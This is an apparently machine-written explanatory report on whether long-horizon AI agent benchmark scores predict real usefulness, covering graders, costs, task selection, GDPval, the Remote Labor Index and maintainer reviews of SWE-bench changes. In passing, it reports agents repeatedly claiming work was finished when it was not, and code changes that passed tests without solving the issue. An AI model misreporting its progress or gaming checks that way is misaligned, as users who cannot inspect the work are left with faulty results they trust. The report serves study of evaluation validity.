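# How well long-horizon AI agent benchmark results predict usefulness to users

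## What long-horizon benchmarks measure and what counts as usefulness

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a set of files. Companies sell agents to write software, analyse data and prepare documents, and buyers want to know how good an agent is before they give it real work. The usual evidence is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the result. The tasks in a long-horizon benchmark need many dependent steps, so an early mistake can spoil work the agent does an hour later.

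Scores on these tests have risen quickly, but agents may not have become correspondingly more useful to people. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Following one score from beginning to end can help show where such a gap could arise.

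### One run, from instruction to score

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) contains 46 tasks that an agent must carry out entirely through a computer terminal. It uses the task format of *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026), an earlier set of 89 mostly shorter tasks. The 46 tasks vary widely. One is to rebuild the financial model for a buyout of the gym chain Planet Fitness, another is to find the bugs in a processor design, and a third is to play chess against a superhuman program, with a score for how long the agent survives.

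In one of the repair tasks, the benchmark's builders deliberately broke a piece of software that should find the tables in scanned documents, put each recognised word into the right cell and write the tables out as files. The run starts with a written instruction, the only specification the agent sees, and a container, a sealed-off computer environment that holds the code, data and tools. The AI model on its own can only produce text. The harness makes it an agent. This is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, passes its commands to the terminal and feeds back the output. Li and colleagues ran nearly all their models in the same harness, Terminus-2, but used OpenAI's Codex for one OpenAI model. The difference matters because a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Someone who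 runs the same model in a different harness is therefore using a different agent.

The agent reads files, edits code, runs it, checks the output and tries again until it stops or time runs out. In the July results, the average run took 231 steps and 85.3 minutes. In a later revision with 17 models instead of 15, the averages were 239 steps and 88.9 minutes, at roughly $10.80 per task. The average times largely reflect the 90-minute limit Li and colleagues set. In the July results, 79% of the unsuccessful runs ended because time expired while the agent was still working. These times also measure how long the agent worked, whereas the "time horizon", another common measure, is based on how long a task takes a skilled human.

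When the run ends, an automatic grader, a program that marks the result, inspects what the agent has left in the container. The grader splits the task into K subtasks, gives each a mark r between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

The weights w are equal by default, but the final goal gets more weight when the task calls for it. Agents can see a few simple checks, which carry little weight. Most of the score comes from hidden cases with harder inputs, such as rotated images, renamed fields and missing values, so an agent cannot do well by writing code that fits only the visible examples.

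Suppose the table repair had five equally weighted subtasks and the agent scored 1, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.6. Then R would be 0.90, or 0.85 if the last subtask counted double. Li and colleagues count a task as solved at 0.95, so the run would fail either way. Near misses like this were more common than passes in the July results. Of 690 runs, 73 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and only 30 reached the pass mark. A table extractor that scores 0.90 may still be useful to someone who can spot the faulty tables and fix them in minutes, but someone who can't spot them will end up with corrupted documents without knowing it.

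The headline score is the share of tasks solved. The best model in July, GPT-5.5, solved 15.2%; in the revision, Grok 4.5 solved 28.3%. The score depends on the test conditions as much as on the agent. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same 46 tasks with at most 60 turns and one hour per run, which is a much harder test under the same name. Terminal-Bench (2026) sets no time limit for its Challenges series. Limits can also change how models rank. In October, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repaired defects in the original, extended the set to 77 tasks and allowed three hours. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, a slow model that often succeeds late, came fourth but would have come ninth with a one-hour limit.

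*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) treats restrictive budgets as a threat to internal validity, which is whether a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. External validity is whether that ability carries over to the setting where people want to use it. A three-hour limit may improve internal validity, but a user who needs the result within an hour still needs a ranking of agents under that shorter limit.

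### What the user gets

Usefulness is what a user gains from an agent after accounting for the time and money spent, the checking required and the errors made. A person who delegates the table repair, for example, gets a piece of software but also has to pay the bill and find out whether the software works. Researchers can't observe usefulness directly, so they measure related outcomes. They look at whether the person who needed the work accepts it, as when a software project's maintainers merge an agent's code, and at how much time the user saves after instructions and corrections are included. They can also judge the quality of the finished work, add up the money it earns, or see whether people keep using the agent when they are free to stop. All of these measures are imperfect, because people accept work they have not checked properly and keep using tools because an employer has paid for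 them.

The agent with the best benchmark score can cost more than its work is worth. In the October results, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, with 48.1% of the tasks solved, and hy4 solved 19.5%. Li and colleagues estimate that each solved task cost $838 with GPT-6 Astra and $19 with hy4, including the money spent on failures. They used list prices with no discount for repeated text, so real bills may be lower. On these figures, a user for whom a solved task is worth $100 would lose money with GPT-6 Astra.

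The harness in this test checked each claim that the work was finished and sent the agent back if it was not. Of all such claims, 92% came from runs that never passed. That figure overstates how unreliable a single claim is, because a failing run can produce many of them; GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 on each task it did not solve. Users have no hidden grader to check the work, though. GPT-6 Astra first claimed to be finished after a median of seven minutes, and in ordinary use the person may take the work at that point and move on.

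The outcomes can also conflict. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company deciding whether to buy a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports 89% on pass@k, a benchmark measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, and says that engineers finish tickets 32% faster. Judged by time saved, the company should buy the assistant. The paper then scores the effect on each group separately, and senior engineers gain (+0.4) while junior engineers (−0.3) and security review (−0.5) lose. The figures are invented and the scale is arbitrary, but the situation is plausible, because an engineer who closes a ticket quickly but leaves a security hole in it creates extra work for someone else.

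They define utility as a change in what a person can do:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

Here C is a list of measures, such as decision quality or retained skill, for a particular person, goal and setting. "Before" can mean the person's ability before they first used the system, to show lasting change, or what they could do today without it, to show help in the moment. Mondal and Bhardwaj keep U as a list because a single number needs weights, and choosing those weights means deciding whose losses count. This notion of usefulness is more demanding than many users of agents need. Someone who hands over a whole task may not care whether their own skill at it improves, though their employer might.

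### How a good score can go with a poor result

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* gathers 28 deployment cases, mostly from education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and names three failures behind them.

Proxy displacement happens when something easy to measure takes the place of what people care about. In one study that Mondal and Bhardwaj cite, code generators had high pass rates but put security vulnerabilities into nearly 40% of their solutions. Temporal collapse means treating performance on the day as lasting ability. For example, students may complete more exercises with an AI system but be no better at the subject a month later. Distributional concealment happens when a good average hides the people or settings for which a system does badly.

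The collection is weak evidence that benchmarks mislead in general, because Mondal and Bhardwaj picked cases that illustrate a gap and don't count the benchmarks that forecast outcomes well. Some of the cases don't involve generative AI. The Epic sepsis model, which missed 67% of sepsis cases after strong internal validation, is a conventional prediction tool. The paper does supply a vocabulary that fits long-horizon benchmarks fairly well. For instance, GPT-6 Astra led in October on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead on the 47 tasks of the older type, and GPT-6 Astra came fourth on systems, performance and security work, where Kimi K3 led. By this benchmark's scores, a systems engineer who chose a model by its overall average would have chosen badly.

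Mondal and Bhardwaj agree in part that better benchmarks would close the gap between results and usefulness, but they argue that making a test harder does nothing if it measures the wrong thing. They regard benchmark performance as necessary but not sufficient evidence of utility. It may not even be necessary, since Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written, although the model got the customer a better result by finding a loophole in the airline's policy.

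### Rank, level and trend

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a separate outcome that matters, such as whether users accept the work or how much time it saves. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the correlation between agents' ranks on a benchmark's tasks and their ranks on tasks outside it. The paper proposes, for instance, ranking agents on the maintenance of industrial chillers and then checking whether the order holds for hydraulic pumps. This would test whether an ability carries over to other tasks, but the pump tasks also come from a benchmark, so the result would not show whether users accept the agents' work.

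Part of the confusion about what scores predict comes from treating three different claims as one. Scores might support the claim that one agent is better than another (rank), that an agent will succeed on a stated share of real tasks (level), or that usefulness is growing at the benchmark's pace (trend). The following figures are invented.

| Agent | Benchmark score | Delegated tasks that users accept | Difference (points) |
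|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| B | 65% | 27% | 38 |
| C | 50% | 24% | 26 |
| D | 35% | 19% | 16 |
| E | 20% | 15% | 5 |

The benchmark ranks the five agents correctly, but its scores differ from the accepted shares by 27 points on average, with the largest gap for the best agent. If the agents were released in order from E to A, the benchmark would show a fourfold improvement where users saw a doubling. The ranking is enough for a buyer who only wants the best of the five, but a manager who plans staffing around an 80% success rate would overestimate how much of the agent's work users accept. Taking a quarter of the benchmark score and adding ten points gives a figure within two points of every accepted share. However, deriving that formula requires first collecting data on accepted shares, and Mondal and Bhardwaj observe that benchmark builders rarely check scores against outcomes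 in use.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found a similar pattern in real data from eight agent benchmarks, though it tested only how well results on some of a benchmark's tasks predict results on the whole set. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across five ways of splitting the data. The predicted scores were less reliable. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, fell from 0.90 to 0.54 in the worst case, and to 0.65 when the agents being predicted ran in a harness that was missing from the earlier data. Ndzomga's explanation is that stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order. This is decent evidence that agents' ranks hold up better than their scores, but it doesn't show that the ranks would hold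 for users' own work, which doesn't share the grader and style of task that the parts of a benchmark have in common.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% does not show that an agent has 82% of the intended capability unless someone has established that the grading rule captures that capability.

In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can do had reached about an hour and was doubling every seven months. The research group Epoch AI warned against concluding that AI could do most one-hour tasks. People still write their own emails, for example, even though most take less than an hour, because the AI doesn't have their calendar or earlier conversations and doesn't know their preferences. Epoch AI had more confidence in the growth rate, but for the kinds of task that software benchmarks usually contain. The rate would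 hold for users' own work only if the gap between that work and benchmark tasks stayed about the same size as scores rose, and in the invented table it does not.

A benchmark's top score can rise partly because the benchmark itself has changed. The best score under the Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench name went from 15.2% in July to 28.3% in the revision and 48.1% in October. Most of the last increase came from 30 new tasks of a kind that GPT-6 Astra is very good at. On the 47 older-type tasks in the October set, the best model solved 14, or 30%, with twice the time.

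For a high benchmark score to translate into a benefit for users, the tasks have to resemble the users' work, the grader has to agree with the people who would use the result, the agent has to succeed often enough to justify the effort of checking its work, and the person and the agent have to work well together. A study of all these conditions together would need agents' benchmark scores and a long record of what users got from those same agents. The strongest studies test one condition at a time, so this report discusses each in turn, beginning with the tasks.

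## How the choice of tasks separates a benchmark from users' work

People who build benchmarks need tasks that an agent can start without further information, that clearly state the required result, that don't cost too much to run, that a person or program can grade, and that at least some current agents fail. These requirements are sensible, but each one excludes some of the work people do.

### How a task gets into a benchmark

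*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, takes its tasks from projects that professionals have already completed in 55 fields of computer-based work. An expert submits a project that took days or weeks, with a description, the input files, the software, the expected result and a way of scoring it. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back for revision, engineers turn it into a task an agent can run, and a committee of experts checks the reference answer and the scoring rule.

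In their examples of good and bad proposals, they reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody can check the result objectively. They accept a task to reproduce an existing game because a program can make the same moves in both versions and compare what happens. But few people who want a game made already have a finished copy of it. A client often works out what they want by looking at drafts, and tasks chosen this way leave out that part of the job because it has no reference answer.

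Making a task self-contained takes away colleagues and shared context. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, private personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. Its prompts include everything the agent needs, and performance fell in a test with less context. Context also matters to people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's paper on time horizons, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it.

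In most of these tests the agent gets one fixed instruction, works alone and hands in one set of files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that people usually go back and forth to settle goals, specify requirements and give feedback. A one-shot test doesn't measure whether an agent asks useful questions early or can cope when the client changes the brief halfway through.

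Cost limits what a benchmark can include. One run of a leading agent on one task in Agents' Last Exam costs $3 to $10 on average, and Sun and colleagues stop each run after five hours. Human graders are also expensive. Experts needed more than an hour for each GDPval comparison.

A benchmark's rules about time and grading can exclude whole kinds of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from freelance projects, started with 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and excluded 21. It excluded search-engine optimisation because the results take too long to appear, and back-end software development because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web-based viewer. It also excluded projects that required the freelancer to deal with other people. The finished benchmark has 240 projects in 23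 of the categories.

Finally, benchmark builders look for tasks that agents fail, because a task that every agent passes can't distinguish between them. Kwa and colleagues warn that benchmarks often consist of tasks chosen because current models struggle with them. *APEX-Agents* (2026) contains 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its builders used language models to make them harder. Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this moved the tasks away from normal work.

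Some benchmark builders try to include the parts of real work that other benchmarks leave out. APEX-Agents places its tasks in 33 simulated workplaces, whose folders typically contain many irrelevant files and half-finished projects. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) adds colleagues played by language models. These additions probably make the tests more realistic, but a simulated colleague can only supply context that the builders thought to write down.

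### How much messiness matters

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of some of these omissions. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to be common in real work and to affect how well agents do.

| What the factors concern | The 16 factors |
|---|---|
| Origin | Comes from real life without simplification; presents a novel situation |
| Surroundings | Change even if the agent does nothing; contain a scarce resource; are hard to reset; make an irreversible mistake likely; make it hard to tell what caused an effect |
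| Success | Scoring not fully automatic; scoring rule partly hidden; a result can fit the wording but miss the purpose; no ready way to check an answer during the run |
| Other parties | Opponents exploit weak play; the work needs real-time coordination |
| Demands on the agent | Must seek out information; must modify itself or build a tool; must improve its own general performance |

Two contractors and one researcher scored each of METR's longer tasks by how many of the 16 factors it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

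Messier tasks tend to take longer, so the researchers first predicted each task's success rate from its length and then measured how far the actual rate differed from that prediction. On HCAST, a set of 97 software and reasoning tasks, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate roughly 8.1% lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

Agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as much. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the cleaner and the messier group, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier one. This is reasonable evidence that agents were not improving only on tidy puzzles. However, even the messier group was clean compared with ordinary work. Extending the 8.1% line from the average task to a research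 paper gives a drop in success of anywhere from 47% to 96%, which is too wide a range, and too far outside the data, to be useful. None of the tasks required cooperation with people, so the analysis can't show how well agents work with colleagues.

Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the factors partly because these looked difficult for the agents of the time. The measured penalty may therefore be too large, and it may not apply to later agents. Such effects are hard to predict. In one small experiment, the researchers took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the question vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it and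 guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

### Two benchmarks of paid work with very different scores

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), both published in autumn 2025, compare agents with paid professionals. A reader could have concluded from GDPval alone that AI was close to matching professionals, or from RLI alone that it could do almost none of their work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
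|---|---|---|
| Task source | Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work | Freelancers supplied finished projects, mostly from Upwork |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Usual output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Grading | Experts compare unlabelled human and AI work | Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's |
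| Best result in the original 2025 paper | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% of projects (Manus) |
| Latest best result in 2026 | 84.9% wins or ties (GPT-5.5, April) | 15.8% of projects (Claude Fable 5, July) |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra.

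The kind of output probably explains most of the difference. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which language models do well. RLI leans towards multimedia, partly because evaluators had to be able to judge each result in their viewer. Agents are weaker at work that needs design or 3D software. The few early successes on RLI fit this explanation. They came mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard. The last two are close to what GDPval tests.

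Task length doesn't seem to explain the difference, although the RLI projects took professionals about four times as long. Brand and Burnham gave length as one of two reasons for the low scores, alongside weakness at multimedia, but the Center for AI Safety later found that agents' success on RLI doesn't fall as the human completion time rises. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Results on APEX-Agents also suggest that length isn't the main cause. Its tasks take experts about two hours on average, yet in February 2026 its best score was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval.

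Graders for GDPval and RLI also judge slightly different things. A win on GDPval means that an expert preferred the AI's file to the professional's, which isn't quite the same as a client accepting it. On RLI, an agent that produces most of a commission but leaves out a file or cuts a video short can fail the whole project. Scale Labs found incomplete work of this kind in 35.7% of the failures it analysed.

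Some of the rise on RLI comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that early runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software installed. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications, and used a second agent to criticise the work and send it back for revision. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other models. The progress is still large, but the published scores don't separate the models' contribution from the effects of extra time, tools and money.

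Which benchmark score is more relevant depends on the user's work. GDPval is the better guide for an analyst who can provide a complete brief and wants a report, while RLI is more useful to a studio that commissions product animations.

### Which occupations the tasks cover

The same mismatch appears across agent benchmarks as a group. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks (72,342 tasks) with the 1,016 occupations in a US government database. They used a language model to match a sample of tasks to fields of work and to skills, and found about 90% agreement between its choices and those of human annotators.

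Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, but it made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work, which they estimate is 70% digital, made up 0.3%. They conclude that benchmark builders favour certain fields because instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check.

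These figures compare benchmarks with the work people do for a living, not the work they delegate to agents. If programmers use agents far more than managers do, a set of mostly coding tasks may represent current users better than workers in general. Counting tasks also ignores each benchmark's influence, since a small benchmark that every AI company reports can matter more than a large one that few people use.

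Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject the goal of matching the economy. They expect AI revenue to concentrate in fields where the most capable models bring high returns, so their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. This choice is reasonable for tracking the most capable models, but the results offer an insurance company very little guidance.

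Agents' Last Exam tries to cover every field of digital work. Sun and colleagues found that 13 of its 55 fields had no tasks in any of 16 major earlier benchmarks. The full collection has 1,490 tasks, though 323 still awaited a final quality check when the paper appeared. The public results use about a tenth of the full collection.

The best combination in the June 2026 paper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 24.0% of the tasks. The same combination scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. It passed 38.1% of the easiest tier, 22.7% of a middle tier, and none of the hardest tier. The middle figure is the most informative about breadth because that tier includes at least one task from every field. Sun and colleagues describe the hardest tier as the workflows on which most agents pass nothing, so that definition nearly guarantees scores close to zero. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* has since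 listed the benchmark among the model's state-of-the-art results, so 24.0% is no longer the best score.

The failures suggest that coding skill doesn't fully carry over to other professions. Sun and colleagues classified the failed runs of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness. In roughly three quarters, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. It often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote improvised scripts where a professional would have used dedicated software.

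### Reweighting a score for a particular user

A user whose work differs from the benchmark's can correct for part of the difference by weighting the results. If s is the share of the user's tasks that belong to a given type, and p is the agent's success rate on that type, then:

$$\text{expected success} = s_1 p_1 + s_2 p_2 + \dots + s_n p_n$$

Suppose agent X succeeds on 80% of coding tasks and 30% of office tasks. A developer whose tasks are 90% coding and 10% office work can expect X to succeed on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of them. An office manager whose tasks are 20% coding and 80% office work can expect it to succeed on 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. A second agent, Y, succeeds on 65% of coding tasks and 55% of office tasks.

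| User | Coding tasks | Office tasks | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 90% | 10% | 75% | 64% |
| Office manager | 20% | 80% | 40% | 57% |

A benchmark with 90% coding tasks would produce accurate scores for the developer's work but lead the office manager to choose the wrong agent. Agent Y is better for anyone whose tasks are less than 62.5% coding. Rankings can therefore mislead users even when every individual result is accurate.

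The answer also depends on whether the user counts tasks or hours. If the office manager's week contains two coding tasks of four hours each and eight office tasks of 15 minutes each, coding is 20% of the tasks but 80% of the hours. Weighted by hours, agent X scores 70% and agent Y 63%, so X is ahead again. If the manager mainly wants to save time, weighting by hours is better, provided that each agent does equally well on short and long tasks of the same type.

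The calculation corrects only for the mix of task types. It assumes that the manager's office tasks resemble the benchmark's, including in how clearly they are specified, and it can't give a success rate for work that isn't in the benchmark.

### When hard tasks understate usefulness

Most of the omissions described so far make benchmarks easier than real work. But benchmarks are also meant to be difficult, so they leave out easy tasks, which has the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues reject a request to apply a colour filter to a video because it is a single edit, and GDPval filtered out tasks that looked as if they would take only about five minutes. People do a lot of this kind of work and may be glad to hand it over to an agent.

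Suppose an agent passes 20% of a benchmark's hard tasks and would pass 95% of simple ones. If three quarters of a user's tasks are simple and the rest are as hard as the benchmark's, the agent will succeed on about 76% of the user's tasks. Users can raise that rate by learning what the agent is good at and doing the rest themselves, whereas on a benchmark every agent has to attempt every task.

The market for small freelance jobs shows some sign of this. Upwork's management said in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, against 19.1% for all projects. According to the article, clients now use AI themselves to translate an ordinary document or write product descriptions. Falling demand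 is only indirect evidence of usefulness, and other causes may have contributed. A low price also doesn't mean that a job is easy for an agent, since half the projects in RLI cost $200 or less.

Success on simple tasks also saves users less time. An agent that saves two minutes on each of 20 small jobs saves 40 minutes, minus the time spent explaining and checking them, while one success on a 29-hour project could save most of a work week. Short tasks aren't always simple, though. An agent that can build a financial model may be unable to write a five-minute reply to a customer if nobody wrote down what the company promised on the phone.

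## Automatic grading compared with the judgment of people who would use the work

A benchmark score can mislead even if the tasks closely resemble a user's work, because the automatic grader may pass work that the user would reject or fail work that the user would accept. The best evidence on both errors comes from software, where researchers can ask the maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes go into the code, to review an agent's changes as they would anyone else's.

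### How tests grade a code change

From August 2024 until early 2026, AI companies routinely reported their new models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that a programmer resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own change.

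The grader then runs two groups of tests, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass on the human fix, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and its change must pass all of them.

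One issue, for instance, is about a function in the mathematics library SymPy that crashes when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The new test gives the function this text and compares the output with the correct expression. This is a fair test of whether the crash is gone, but it doesn't check whether the new code is readable, follows the project's conventions, duplicates an existing function, or alters unrelated files. Tests also miss any bug that appears only on inputs their writers didn't include. Maintainers care about all of this because they will have to work with the code for years.

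SWE-bench Verified is barely a long-horizon benchmark by human standards. The developers who screened its tasks estimated that fewer than 10% would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. It is included here because the most careful comparison of test results with maintainers' judgments used this benchmark.

### What maintainers thought of changes that passed

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the automatic tests.

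METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. The maintainers worked in GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted a change or asked for revisions and gave a reason. They knew the changes had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests. This helped the agents, which had not been asked to write any.

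The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. As the projects had merged all 47, the rejections show how much reviewers' opinions and standards vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by the human one:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{agent's acceptance}}{\text{human acceptance}} = \frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%, because that is half the rate at which they accepted human work that was good enough to merge.

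After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on roughly 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after adjustment. For these figures, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

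The unadjusted rate is closer to what someone would see if they sent an agent's first attempt to one of these projects. The adjusted rate is better for comparing agents with people, provided that maintainers reject good AI changes about as often as good human ones. Even then, the comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after feedback, and because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes.

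METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so missing finishing touches explain only part of the gap.

Maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests mainly because the code was poor, it broke something else, or it didn't properly solve the problem. The last reason is the most damaging for the benchmark, since the tests are supposed to check whether the problem is solved. Quality problems may be easier to fix. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of them, and says it isn't concluding that agents can't pass review.

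The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without doing what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests with 60 changes, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more. Its progress was largely in attempts that would once have failed the tests and now had only quality problems, which is useful mainly to maintainers who are willing to tidy up the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

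There is much less evidence on whether the gap is growing, and five models are too few to settle it. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the difference was in the opposite direction.

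METR had done a smaller comparison in 2025, with 18 tasks, one model, and its own staff as reviewers. The later study is more reliable, but its tasks are much smaller. Its human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. The 24-point gap therefore doesn't show how much tests and maintainers would disagree about a project that takes days. The gap could well be larger for such a project, because a longer change gives an agent more opportunities to make poor design choices.

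The study also used a single harness, and its newest model dates from September 2025. Newer models may do better, though the little evidence on them suggests people who need the work still find fault with it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### When tests reject correct work

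SWE-bench Verified exists because the original SWE-bench, from 2023, rejected too many correct solutions. One of the original tasks was based on an issue about a scikit-learn function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to show a warning with exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't read, so a sensible fix had almost no chance of passing.

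OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks overall. The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 tasks that became SWE-bench Verified. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones.

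The screening still missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One SymPy task described a single problem with a function, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three problems.

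These figures apply only to tasks that OpenAI audited because o3 failed them. The flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as an earlier estimate. The audit wasn't designed to find tests so lenient that they pass bad work, because models would tend to solve those tasks, which would keep them out of the audit.

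METR's maintainers found fewer wrongly rejected changes. They reviewed the 31 changes that had failed the tests, on 27 issues, and found a valid change on only one issue. The two results are compatible because an agent that fails an unfair test may also have got the task wrong, and one case in 27 doesn't exclude a true rate of nearly a fifth. For the models METR studied, wrong passes were evidently much more common than wrong failures, so the benchmark overstated how much of their work maintainers would accept.

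Contamination, which is when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training, can also help a model pass flawed tests. The code, discussions and fixes behind SWE-bench Verified are public. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

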